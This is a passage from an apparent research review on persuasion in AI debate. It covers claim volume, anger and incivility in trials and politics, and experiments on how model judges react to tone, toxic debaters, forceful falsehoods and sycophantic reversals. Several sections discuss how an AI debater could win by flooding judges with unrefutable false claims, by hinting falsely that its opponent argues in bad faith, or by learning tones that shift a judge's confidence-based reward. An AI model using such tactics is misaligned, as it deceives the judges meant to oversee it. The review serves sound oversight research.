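The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI, with a margin of error of less than two points. Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive, so the tie came mainly from slowing the AI down and shortening its messages.

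Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it can supply. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that padding alone would not have worked.

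The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did, and its lead was no smaller after the researchers adjusted for these differences, so it did not win by sounding more certain. By contrast, earlier work by Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that extreme words such as "absolutely" helped explain why a language model was more persuasive than people. Neither study varied how confidently the same AI made the same claims, so neither shows what effect that would have.

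The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims but did no better. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing their points well or responding to what the other person had written.

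### Whether volume is substance or dominance

A judge has good reason to be more impressed by a debater who gives 37 true and relevant facts than by one who gives 12. Some evidence suggests that the large volume of material the AI produced was substantive in this way. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them or how much they enjoyed the chat. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders. Over five to ten months, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect fell from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so the AI's effect would probably have faded faster than the human one if the AI had merely overwhelmed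 people.

A persuasive chatbot can make many claims and still be accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes one that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, and 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. In the earlier study, the most persuasive models and instructions were also the least accurate.

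But in the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones, and they left people feeling just as well informed. People were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and that long, rapid messages may leave them less chance to think of objections. If so, a debater could dominate an exchange by saying more, regardless of the merits of their case.

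When listeners cannot check the claims they hear, a large number of claims persuades them in the same way whether or not the claims have substance. In a debate, the opponent is responsible for pointing out claims that lack it. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations had no opponent, and each person heard only one side.

Most experimenters give both debaters the same word limit, which removes the AI's advantage in length, but a debater can still make more claims than its opponent has room to refute. Suppose each debater has 100 words, a claim takes 10 and a proper refutation takes 30. If one debater makes ten false claims, its opponent can refute only three. Irving and colleagues expected this tactic to fail because one exposed flaw could decide a debate. The experiments with witnesses give some support to this, since people who learned of a single confident mistake became less willing to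 believe the rest of the testimony. To learn whether judges give more weight to the three refuted claims or the seven unanswered ones, experimenters would need to run a debate in which one side makes many unsupported claims and the other refutes a few of them.

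## Whether hostility persuades people in courtrooms and public argument

Hostility usually makes people think less of the speaker, but its effect on their decisions is weaker and less consistent. Most of the evidence comes from mock trials, legal briefs and politics, where anger and insults sometimes hurt the speaker's case, sometimes help it and often make no measurable difference to the outcome.

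A debater can attack an argument, attack the person who made it, or show anger or contempt. If B points to the shark's unusual immune system in the shark debate, A could attack the argument by replying that this system does not stop every tumour, or attack B by accusing B of hiding medical reports. A could also show contempt by calling B's answer pathetic, which gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Debate cannot work unless debaters attack each other's arguments, so the case for civility is a case against only personal attacks, anger and contempt.

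### Attacks on arguments and attacks on people

Pointing out a flaw in the other side's case can change what jurors decide. *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment in which a defence lawyer promised an alibi witness who never appeared. The empty promise made jurors less inclined to convict, but this advantage disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out the missing witness. The optimistic view of AI debate relies on corrections of this kind.

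Personal attacks have had mixed results. Larson and Brodsky (2010), in *When Cross-Examination Offends*, had a prosecutor ask expert witnesses intrusive personal questions related to their gender. Mock jurors found both male and female experts more credible after such questioning, thought less of the prosecutor and his case, and were more likely to think the evidence favoured the defence.

Insinuating questions can sway people even when intrusive ones do not. In another experiment, 105 people read an account of a rape trial in which a lawyer's question implied that either the victim or an expert had a bad reputation. The question made the expert less credible, even when the expert denied the implication or the judge upheld an objection. It did not affect the victim's credibility.

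Jurors probably treat an insinuation as evidence about whether they can trust the witness, and an intrusive question mostly as evidence about the lawyer. If so, an AI debater may gain little by calling its opponent stupid but more by hinting that the opponent has misled people before. A judge who cannot check the hint may find it hard to ignore, even after the opponent denies it.

### A dislikeable expert witness

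In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) tested whether an arrogant manner weakens testimony even when jurors have plenty of information about the quality of the evidence. In two experiments, 456 people chose between a death sentence and life in prison for a convicted murderer. The instructions tied the choice to whether he was likely to be violent again, and a psychologist testified that he was.

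In the strong version of the testimony, the psychologist had trained at Yale, had 14 years of relevant experience and had interviewed the man for 15 hours. In the weak version, the psychologist had never specialised in assessing violence and had spent 30 minutes with him. The researchers made the psychologist likeable or dislikeable in each version. The likeable psychologist was modest and respectful, and said "of course" when asked to repeat something. The dislikeable one boasted, contradicted people aggressively and called questions redundant.

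Participants rated the expert's credibility, the testimony's value and its weight, each from 0 to 100. Younan and Martire averaged the three ratings to measure persuasiveness. In the first experiment, all the testimony was written.

| Evidence | Expert's manner | Persuasiveness | Recommended death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Likeable | 84.5 | 34.5% |
| Strong | Dislikeable | 72.8 | 43.9% |
| Weak | Likeable | 62.7 | 22.0% |
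| Weak | Dislikeable | 47.9 | 26.8% |

The dislikeable manner lowered the expert's persuasiveness by 12 to 15 points, with no clear difference in the size of the drop between strong and weak evidence. Yet participants recommended death, the sentence the testimony supported, slightly more often after hearing from the dislikeable expert. That difference could easily be due to chance, and in the second experiment they recommended death less often after hearing from the dislikeable expert.

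The second experiment put part of the testimony on film and added a neutral expert. The likeable expert was no more persuasive than the neutral one, but the dislikeable expert was 12 points less persuasive. People seem to assume that an expert is pleasant until they learn otherwise, since they rated the neutral expert 38 out of 50 for likeability, compared with 40 for the likeable expert and 22.5 for the dislikeable one. But the neutral testimony was entirely in writing, so the film itself may explain some of the gap between the neutral and dislikeable experts. Rudeness also nearly cancelled the benefit of good evidence, since a dislikeable expert with strong evidence scored 69 for persuasiveness and a likeable expert with weak evidence scored 67.

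Younan and Martire suggest that worries about the effect of likeability on sentences may be misplaced, but their two experiments are too small to settle this. Across both, 31% of participants recommended death after a dislikeable expert and 28% after a likeable one, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the difference. In the second experiment, each extra point of persuasiveness was associated with 3.6% higher odds of a death sentence. If that link were causal, a 12-point drop in persuasiveness would lower the share recommending death from 27% to about 20%, a change these experiments could easily miss. The quality of the evidence, including whether the psychologist had spent 15 hours or 30 minutes with the man, also had no statistically significant effect on sentences. If it barely affected participants' choices, the psychologist's manner was unlikely to affect them either.

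The persuasiveness ratings may be a better guide to AI debate than the sentences jurors chose. A debate judge has to decide whom to believe, while a juror's choice of sentence also depends on moral views about the death penalty. But the dislikeable expert was boastful, condescending and quarrelsome, so the ratings cannot show which of these traits made the expert less persuasive.

### Angry and aggressive lawyers

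Lawyers often hear that showing anger in court will make them more credible. Harvard Kennedy School's *Closing with Emotion* summarises three experiments on this advice that Jessica Salerno and colleagues published in 2018. The researchers filmed actors giving the same closing argument in a gruesome murder case, either angrily or in a neutral tone. They showed the films to 113 students and then to two online groups of 220 and 273 people, and asked each viewer how likely they would be to hire the lawyer.

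Anger helped male lawyers and hurt female lawyers. Viewers who wanted to hire an angry man praised his conviction and power, while those who rejected an angry woman called her shrill or obnoxious, though both had said the same words. The third experiment used three actors of each sex, so the result did not depend on one pair of performances, and ratings of how effectively the lawyer had argued followed the same pattern.

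People could prefer to hire an angry lawyer without being more persuaded by one, so an experiment by Salerno on jury deliberation comes closer to measuring persuasion. According to ASU News' *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence*, participants read arguments from a holdout, a juror who disagreed with the rest. The arguments were essentially the same whether the holdout expressed them with anger, with fear or neutrally. Participants became less confident in their own verdict after a male holdout expressed anger and more confident after a female holdout did. Male and female participants both reacted this way. Only 7% of participants changed their verdict.

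The Jury Expert's *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence* (2016) attributes the difference between men and women to the stereotype that anger is a male emotion, so a woman who shows it violates expectations. Earlier experiments had found that anger makes men seem more competent and women seem less competent.

The change in confidence can do harm even though few verdicts changed. Suppose a debater's anger lowers a judge's confidence in the opponent's answer from 80% to 70%. The angry debater still loses, but under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule its score rises from −2.32 to −1.74, while the opponent's falls from −0.32 to −0.51. Training on these scores could encourage anger even if anger never changed a verdict.

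*Effects of Attorney Presentation Style, Attorney Gender, and Juror Gender* (Hahn and Clayton, 1996) found that aggressive defence lawyers were more successful than passive ones, even though students did not rate them as more competent overall. In the experiment, 135 students read about an assault and robbery, watched a defence lawyer question a witness and gave a verdict. Only male students responded to the difference in style, and they responded most when the lawyer was also a man.

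The experiment compared aggressive lawyers with passive ones, so its results may reflect the harm of seeming passive more than any benefit of aggression. If a lawyer questions a witness timidly, jurors might wonder whether the lawyer believes in the client's case. A calm but firm lawyer might have done as well as an aggressive one.

*Cross-examination of the expert witness* (Gibbs, Sigal and colleagues, 1989) compared hostile with non-hostile questioning and found no simple advantage for either. The study showed 91 students a trial over psychological injuries and also varied whether the lawyer asked leading questions, which suggest their own answer. Students thought a hostile lawyer was more effective without leading questions, while a non-hostile lawyer was more effective with them. Diamond and colleagues note that neither hostility nor the type of question affected verdicts. However, with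 about 23 students per version, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

Jurors rarely talk about a lawyer's manner when they deliberate. Diamond and colleagues showed filmed trials to people called for jury service in Illinois and recorded 94 of their deliberations. The jurors mentioned lawyers 379 times, about four times per deliberation, but only 25 of these comments were about the lawyers' personal qualities or the jurors' reactions to them. When the researchers staged one of the trials live with experienced lawyers, the lawyers who watched were dismayed at how seldom the jurors mentioned them. The transcripts give little support to the idea that jurors decide cases by consciously comparing the lawyers' personalities, though Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that people may not mention, or even notice, everything that influences them.

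### Heated language in legal briefs

Legal briefs resemble speeches in an AI debate more than closing arguments do, because the judge reads them and can compare the two sides' texts. In *An empirical analysis of emotional language in legal briefs*, Escalante, Black and colleagues examined 1,677 US Supreme Court cases from the 1984 to 2007 terms. They used a program to count emotional words such as "outrageous" and "wonderful" in each side's main brief, then estimated how the count related to the justices' votes.

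| Side | Chance of a justice's vote, little emotional language | Chance of a justice's vote, much emotional language |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner, who asked the court to hear the case | 61% | 56% |
| Respondent | 44% | 37% |

These differences are correlations. The researchers did not control which lawyers used emotional language, so the lawyers who used it may have had weaker cases. The count also included pleasant emotions and did not distinguish anger at an injustice from contempt for the other side.

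Heated briefs can lose more often even if tone has no effect on the court, because lawyers may write more heatedly when their cases are weak. Suppose there are 100 strong cases, which win 70% of the time, and 100 weak ones, which win 40% of the time, whatever the tone of the brief. If lawyers write heatedly in 20 of the strong cases and 60 of the weak ones, the heated briefs will win 47.5% of the time and the calm ones 60%. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that heated writing had lowered the win rate by 12.5 percentage points.

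Long and Christensen (2013), in *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack*, propose that people write more forcefully when they sense that they are losing an argument. In an earlier study, they had found that appeals failed more often when the briefs contained many intensifiers, such as "clearly" and "obviously". But when the court's own opinion also contained many intensifiers, appellants who used many of them were more likely to win, so it seemed unlikely that intensifiers simply caused appeals to fail. They also found that judges used more intensifiers when writing dissents. Dissenting judges already know that they have lost, so their wording cannot have caused the defeat.

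The same could happen in AI debate. A debater that has to defend a false answer may run out of evidence and turn to scorn. A judge who treated scorn as a sign of weakness would then often be right, at least until debaters learned in training not to show scorn.

A court can also punish hostility deliberately. Long and Christensen cite a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court of Utah declined to consider a claim that seemed to have merit, because the brief was "replete with unfounded accusations" against the integrity of the lower court. The side that filed the brief lost because the judges chose to enforce a standard of conduct, whether or not they found the legal argument convincing.

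*What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, a review that draws on more than 26,000 Supreme Court briefs, found that more experienced lawyers used more emotional language in the parties' briefs once other factors were taken into account. It also describes research in which male justices were less receptive to emotional language from men but more receptive to it from women. Similarly, in *At the Supreme Court women are more likely to be successful*, Gleason, Jones and McBean (2018) link success at the court to writing that fits gender norms, but only when a male justice writes the opinion.

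The same stereotypes could explain both the findings on briefs and the experiments in which anger helped men, although the two seem contradictory at first. Readers could be rewarding people who behave as a stereotype prescribes, if they associate anger with men and emotional writing in general with women. The research on briefs supports this explanation less firmly than the experiments do because it is correlational.

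### Incivility in politics

Insults might seem more useful to politicians than to lawyers, because politicians' supporters may enjoy seeing an opponent humiliated. *The Montagu Principle* (Frimer and Skitka, 2018) tested this idea in two studies of the US Congress and President Trump and in four experiments, with 4,837 participants. The title refers to M. W. Montagu's remark that "civility costs nothing and buys everything". In the experiments, people judged either real exchanges between Trump and his adversaries or a speech by an invented politician.

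Civility never harmed the speaker's reputation and often improved it. Even self-described diehard supporters of Trump thought better of him when he answered a personal attack civilly. Uncivil remarks lowered the speaker's reputation, mainly by making the speaker seem less warm. They had less effect on how dominant or honest the speaker seemed, and little effect on the reputation of the person attacked.

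Incivility also had little effect on who people thought had won the exchange. This matters more for AI debate than the damage to reputation, because if people can dislike a debater and still declare it the winner, their dislike will do little to discourage rudeness in training.

Incivility also makes people want to hear less from a politician, even when it catches their attention, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. A debater would escape this penalty because a judge, unlike a voter, has to read the whole transcript.

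Loyalty did not protect Trump in these experiments, but people differ in what they regard as uncivil. *Incivility Does Not Exist* found that people with authoritarian tendencies or populist beliefs, among others, tended to see less incivility, and that whether people punish a candidate for incivility depends partly on whether they perceive it. A judge who regards a sneer as plain speaking may not mark the debater down for it.

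Hostility can also reduce people's trust in institutions, not just in the hostile speaker. In *The New Videomalaise* (2005), Diana Mutz and Byron Reeves showed people either civil or uncivil versions of televised political disagreements with the same political content. The uncivil versions lowered viewers' trust in government. Other researchers have found that witnessing incivility can distract people from the issues and make their thinking less open-minded. An exchange of insults might therefore make a debate judge less accurate even if neither side gains from it.

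### Calm arguments and assertive people

In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly credit replies that change their view. They compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, only one of which had earned credit. The credited replies tended to use calmer language.

This is again a correlation, and calm writers may also reason better. The forum's rules forbid rudeness, so the comparison is mostly between calm replies and slightly less calm ones. Its users had also asked for counterarguments, so we can't infer from the result how well insults would work on readers who hadn't.

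Dominance can increase a person's influence when it takes the form of assertiveness instead of insult. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied groups working on shared tasks. Members with more dominant personalities seemed more competent to the rest of their group and to outside observers, even after the researchers allowed for their actual ability. They behaved in ways that others took as signs of competence, and this gave them more influence. Pulford and colleagues' tentative finding that dominant students prevailed more often with weak evidence is consistent with this.

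The groups Anderson and Kilduff studied help to explain why hostility and dominance have such different effects. Someone who speaks up readily seems to know the answer, whereas someone who insults a colleague mainly seems unpleasant. Frimer and Skitka's results fit this account, because incivility affected how cold speakers seemed more than how dominant they seemed. Insults are therefore an unreliable way to look competent, and a debater could probably look more competent, and less unpleasant, by being assertive and polite.

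### Applying this to anonymous AI debaters

In Salerno's experiments, the speaker's gender was the factor that most clearly determined whether anger helped or hurt. A judge who reads a transcript by "debater A" and "debater B" has no face, voice or name from which to infer gender. Anger could still affect the judge, who might respond to an angry AI as people did to an angry man, to an angry woman, or in some other way. Averaging the results for men and women would not predict the response, because neither group resembles a speaker with no gender. Developers who gave the debaters human names or voices could bring gender stereotypes back.

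Anonymous debaters also have no loyal supporters, though a judge may already favor one answer. A judge who doubts vaccines could enjoy seeing a debater ridicule the scientific consensus, and might not consider the ridicule uncivil. Frimer and Skitka's results give some reason to expect even this judge to prefer civility, but they concern a politician's reputation, and a judge can like a debater without believing its answer.

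Fixed turns and equal word limits should remove some of the advantages of dominance. When both sides write simultaneously, a debater cannot interrupt, speak more often or answer first. But it can still sound assertive and set the terms of the argument by declaring one point decisive, as the debaters did in Liu and colleagues' anchoring condition.

The finding that rudeness makes speakers less persuasive is more likely to carry over to AI debate, because participants in Younan and Martire's first experiment found the dislikeable expert less persuasive even when they only read the testimony. But they read testimony from one expert and had to form an opinion of that person. A judge comparing two debaters may care less about their characters, especially if both are rude.

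False accusations are probably more dangerous than insults in written debate, because a charge of dishonesty gives the judge a reason to discount everything the opponent has said. A program can check whether debater B invented a quotation, but if debater A says that B is arguing in bad faith, B can only deny it. In the experiment on insinuating questions, a denial did not restore the expert's credibility.

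## Whether forceful or rude language sways model judges

Model judges respond to tone, but not always in the speaker's favour. When they compared two finished answers, an emotional tone often counted against an answer. Toxic speakers won most debates in one set of simulations, but those debates had no judge and ended when one side gave in.

### Forceful falsehoods against neutral truths

Agarwal and Khanna, who set a forceful defender of a false answer against a neutral defender of the true one, call the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer the persuasion override rate. This rate counts a hesitant mistake the same as a confident one, so they also weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

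confidence-weighted rate = total confidence in verdicts for false answers / total confidence in all verdicts

The study multiplied two measures of the judge's confidence. The first is the judge's own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5. The second is the probability the judge gives its chosen answer when it has to name one of the two, which lies between 0.5 and 1. A judge that rates its confidence at 4 and gives its answer a probability of 0.92 scores 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736.

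Suppose a judge picks the false answer on three questions out of ten, an override rate of 30%. If its confidence is 0.4 when it is wrong and 0.8 when it is right, weighting each verdict by confidence lowers the rate to 18%. A second judge with the same override rate but those confidences reversed has a weighted rate of 46%. The second judge would do more harm in training whenever a debater's reward depends on the judge's confidence, as it does under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule.

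The five judges were open versions of Llama, Mistral, Granite, Qwen and Phi with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026. In each test, the same model played both debaters and the judge, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters. Each debater spoke once and could not reply.

Agarwal and Khanna varied the limit on answer length from 30 to 300 words. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, Mistral did worse again, while Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little detail to expose a falsehood, and that long ones overwhelm the judge with emotive language. But small models may simply handle long texts badly. Because both sides always had the same limit, the results do not show whether a debater gains by writing more than its opponent.

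The judges were usually less confident when they were wrong, but Phi-4, one of the two largest models, was often confident even when it was wrong. Most models made more confident mistakes on ordinary questions than on questions meant to trick them.

Only the false side used forceful language, so these results cannot show how much that language swayed the judges. Small models often accepted a confident falsehood over a plainly stated truth, but they might have accepted it just as often if the speaker had stated it calmly.

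### Debates with a toxic speaker

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Alison Moldovan-Mauer and Benedikt Mangold tested hostility on both sides of the question. They had pairs of models debate 64 controversial topics, such as whether museums should be free or whether to ban gambling. Each model tried to convince the other, and the debate ended when they agreed. The researchers made some speakers mildly, moderately or heavily toxic and ran up to 1,000 debates at each level.

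| Model | Toxic speaker won | First speaker won | Largest increase in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 60–61% | 68–69% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 61–64% | 66% | 74% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 74–75% | 58–62% | 143% |

The ranges cover speakers for and against the motion. All three models are open models from 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind the current leaders. The smallest was the most affected, but three models from different developers are too few to show that size was the reason.

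The questions had no correct answer, and no independent judge decided the debates. A speaker won if its opponent conceded, so winning did not require persuading a third party. A model playing a toxic character may also be less willing to concede. If so, it would win more often and its debates would last longer, even if its insults persuaded nobody. The debates did last longer; with Mistral, the average rose from 8.3 arguments without toxicity to 20.1 with heavy toxicity. To separate the effect of hostility from that of stubbornness, researchers would need to compare toxic speakers with polite ones who are equally unwilling to concede.

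Speaking first gave Llama and GPT-OSS a larger advantage than being toxic did. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the first argument acts as an anchor, and that models trained to please people tend to agree with whatever they read.

The level of toxicity had no significant effect on win rates for Llama or Mistral. Llama usually refused to produce heavily toxic debates, leaving too few to analyse, so its 25% increase in debate length comes from moderate toxicity. Mistral's debates were longer with mild toxicity (15.1 arguments) than with moderate toxicity (13.1).

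The researchers report that moderate and heavy toxicity may be counterproductive for GPT-OSS, but their figures do not support this. The side arguing for the motion won 54% of debates without toxicity, 57% with mild toxicity, 45% with moderate toxicity and 44% with heavy toxicity. The other side won the rest, so its share rose whenever the first side's share fell. The figures therefore show which side of the motion did better at each level, but not whether toxic speakers did worse.

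A model that gives way in a debate is sometimes right to do so. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two models questioned each other's answers to 10,112 problems about cause and effect, with no judge and no assigned answers to defend. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 78.0% before the debate to 87.5% after it, and Qwen3's rose from 84.2% to 89.4%. A model that can be talked out of a wrong answer is useful, provided that arguments sway it more easily than abuse does. *CRAwDAD* did not vary tone, and *Beyond Inefficiency* has no correct answers, so neither experiment tests whether arguments sway models more easily than abuse.

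### Emotional and hesitant answers

The most recent test of tone covers judges from 2026. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text. Each judge saw two correct answers to the same question, one clearer than the other. In the tone test, one answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. An angry answer to an arithmetic problem about car prices began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

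When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so the model usually preferred a less clear but unemotional answer. In some pairs, the unemotional answer was written in slang, such as "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". Tone influenced all eight decision models more than any other feature tested, and the result held when the researchers changed the format of the request.

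Ordinary language models also reacted to tone. The five from 2026 were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which are much closer to today's best models than the judges in the other tone experiments. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges' reactions to emotional tone had not weakened since 2024.

These verdicts are not necessarily errors. The judges were instructed to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, and a reader who wants help with a sum may reasonably prefer not to be berated. Both answers were correct, so the test does not show that anger would make a judge reject a correct answer. A debate differs from this test because the judge has to decide which answer is right, and a hostile debater insults its opponent instead of the reader.

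The results also varied greatly between rewritten answers, with some changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Differences between the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the ordinary language models changed their verdicts. If tone itself were responsible, its effect should be more even. The researchers warn that some rewrites may have damaged the explanation.

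Even so, the results are a problem for developers who plan to keep only confident verdicts. Most features in the study mainly changed verdicts that the decision models had been unsure of. Across those tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone also changed confident verdicts, and it often moved a judge's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. If that probability served as a reward, a debater could learn to avoid or adopt a tone even if that tone never changed a verdict.

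Neither the tone test nor Agarwal and Khanna's experiment shows how a model judge treats an honest debater who writes "probably" where the evidence is incomplete. In the tone test, a fearful answer may sound less certain than a cheerful one, but fear also adds emotion, and the fall to 42% is for all four tones combined. Agarwal and Khanna removed every sign of doubt, but only from the false side. Researchers could measure the effect of hedging by adding the same mild hedge to true and false answers in turn while keeping the evidence and emotional tone fixed.

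### Legal content and rhetorical form

Legal disputes resemble AI debate more closely, because two advocates try to win over a third party. Suttle and Lillis (*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, 2026) chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They took this disagreement as a sign that competent lawyers could defend either outcome. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Models then judged the cases in 20 set-ups that varied the model and how much it reasoned before deciding. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which were among the best models in late 2025 but are now about a year old.

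Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so a judge that was indifferent to the advocates' skill should find for each of them about half of the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far a judge departed from this:

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. All the judges were persuadable. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the better advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. The average over all pairs of advocates ranged from 58% to 70% across judges.

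An advocate might win by finding better legal points or by presenting the same points more convincingly. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates were losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them and stronger advocates. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but only slightly, and no individual drop was statistically significant.

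They then had a model argue against itself, with only one copy seeing the summary. That copy won 51% to 68% of trials in each of the eight comparisons, although only one result was statistically significant on its own. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two advocates tested, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did. Legal content therefore seems to matter somewhat.

The rest of the persuasion should not all be attributed to rhetoric. The advocates may have thought of most of the real arguments without help, in which case the summary gave them little new content. A skilled advocate may also apply a familiar argument to the facts more precisely, which is reasoning rather than tone. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the persuasion came from form.

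For their second approach, they assumed that models know American law better than Irish law. If judges respond to legal substance, the advocates' skill should matter more where the models know more. As this predicts, persuadability was lower for the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the difference was significant in only 13, and with five cases per country, the choice of cases could explain some of the differences.

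Human readers did not fully share the model judges' preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. Both graduates, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have been responding to features that the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so their ratings are a poor guide to what most lawyers find persuasive.

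Model judges also differed in how they responded to the number of arguments an advocate made. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups, and GPT-5.1 with little reasoning, favoured the one who made fewer. A debater might therefore learn to make many arguments or to concentrate on one or two, depending on which model judge it was trained against.

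A judge that seems to resist persuasion may be unable to follow the arguments. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability of any judge, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides. When it read only the argument against its original decision, it changed that decision 82% of the time. A developer who chose judges only because skilled advocates could not sway them might choose one that decides almost at random.

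One-sided arguments also had different effects when presented as part of a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning reversed its decision in 11% of trials when it read an opposing argument with no reminder of that decision, and in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. GPT-5.1 did the opposite, holding more firmly to a decision it could see. If models often give way just because someone contradicts them, the toxic speakers' success is weaker evidence about judges, who hear from two sides and have no single speaker to please.

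### Attacking arguments and speech ratings

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which predates the study with human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined which arguments are more attacking and which ones win. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions that the models answered consistently. The models then debated both for and against their own answers, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Newer models have since replaced all five.

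All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had originally given. GPT-5 then compared the arguments each debater had made for and against that answer, without being told which were which. It tended to rate the arguments against the original answer as clearer, more relevant, better supported and more attacking. The debaters therefore tended to attack more when arguing for the side on which they won less often.

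This does not show that attacking made them lose. Carro and colleagues did not tell debaters to attack more or less, and a debater may attack because its position is hard to defend, just as lawyers may write heatedly in weak cases. The judge's opinions may also explain much of the result. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was debating. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, it would have favoured arguments that matched those opinions, even if the arguments were worse.

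A speech can get high ratings from GPT-5 for clarity and evidence and still lose the debate, which matters for anyone who wants to grade speeches instead of picking winners. Scoring these qualities separately may not reduce the influence of style, because a model's rating of "clarity" may depend on style too.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human ratings of 631 whole speeches on controversial topics. The speeches averaged about 600 words. Fifteen people had rated each one from 1 to 5 as an opening speech in support of its topic. The 23 model judges included versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all at least a generation behind current models.

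Some models agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other, while models with fewer than 7 billion parameters generally did worse. But the stronger models gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. The largest Qwen model and people both gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but the model gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did.

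Sternlicht and colleagues' results show that capable models roughly share people's taste in speeches. They do not establish that this taste favours the truth or that the models ignore style. If people and models both prefer a confident, polished speech, they will agree while making the same mistake. The raters were supposed to treat tone as part of a good speech, and the researchers did not vary tone while keeping the argument fixed.

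Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by human experts. One of them, Llama 3.3, most often praised GPT-4.1's speeches for coherence and clarity. Nobody collected human ratings of these speeches, so it is unclear whether people would also have preferred them or whether model judges particularly favor the way models write.

### Rudeness in the judge's instructions

Separately from the debaters' tone, a developer can be polite or rude to the judge itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked eight models to score how relevant passages were to search queries. They kept the scoring rules identical and changed only the surrounding words, from very rude to very deferential. A rude version included the line "Don't waste my time with explanations."

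Only DeepSeek V4 Flash responded strongly and consistently across the five levels of politeness. It had been more lenient than human assessors and became stricter when the instructions were either very rude or very deferential. This brought its scores closer to the human ones, but Zhang and Li warn against concluding that it had become better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly showed small or irregular changes. The models date from 2026, and newer versions have replaced some of them.

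Their explanation is that tone changes how strictly a judge scores more than how well it tells good passages from bad ones. Suppose a judge scores passages 0.5 points too high on average, and rude instructions lower its scores by 0.2. Its scores are then only 0.3 points too high, so they agree better with human scores. If the same judge had started 0.5 points too low, rudeness would have left it 0.7 points too low. In both cases, its ability to tell good passages from bad ones could be unchanged. Zhang and Li tested this idea on seven models and found that agreement tended to rise when tone moved the average score towards the human average.

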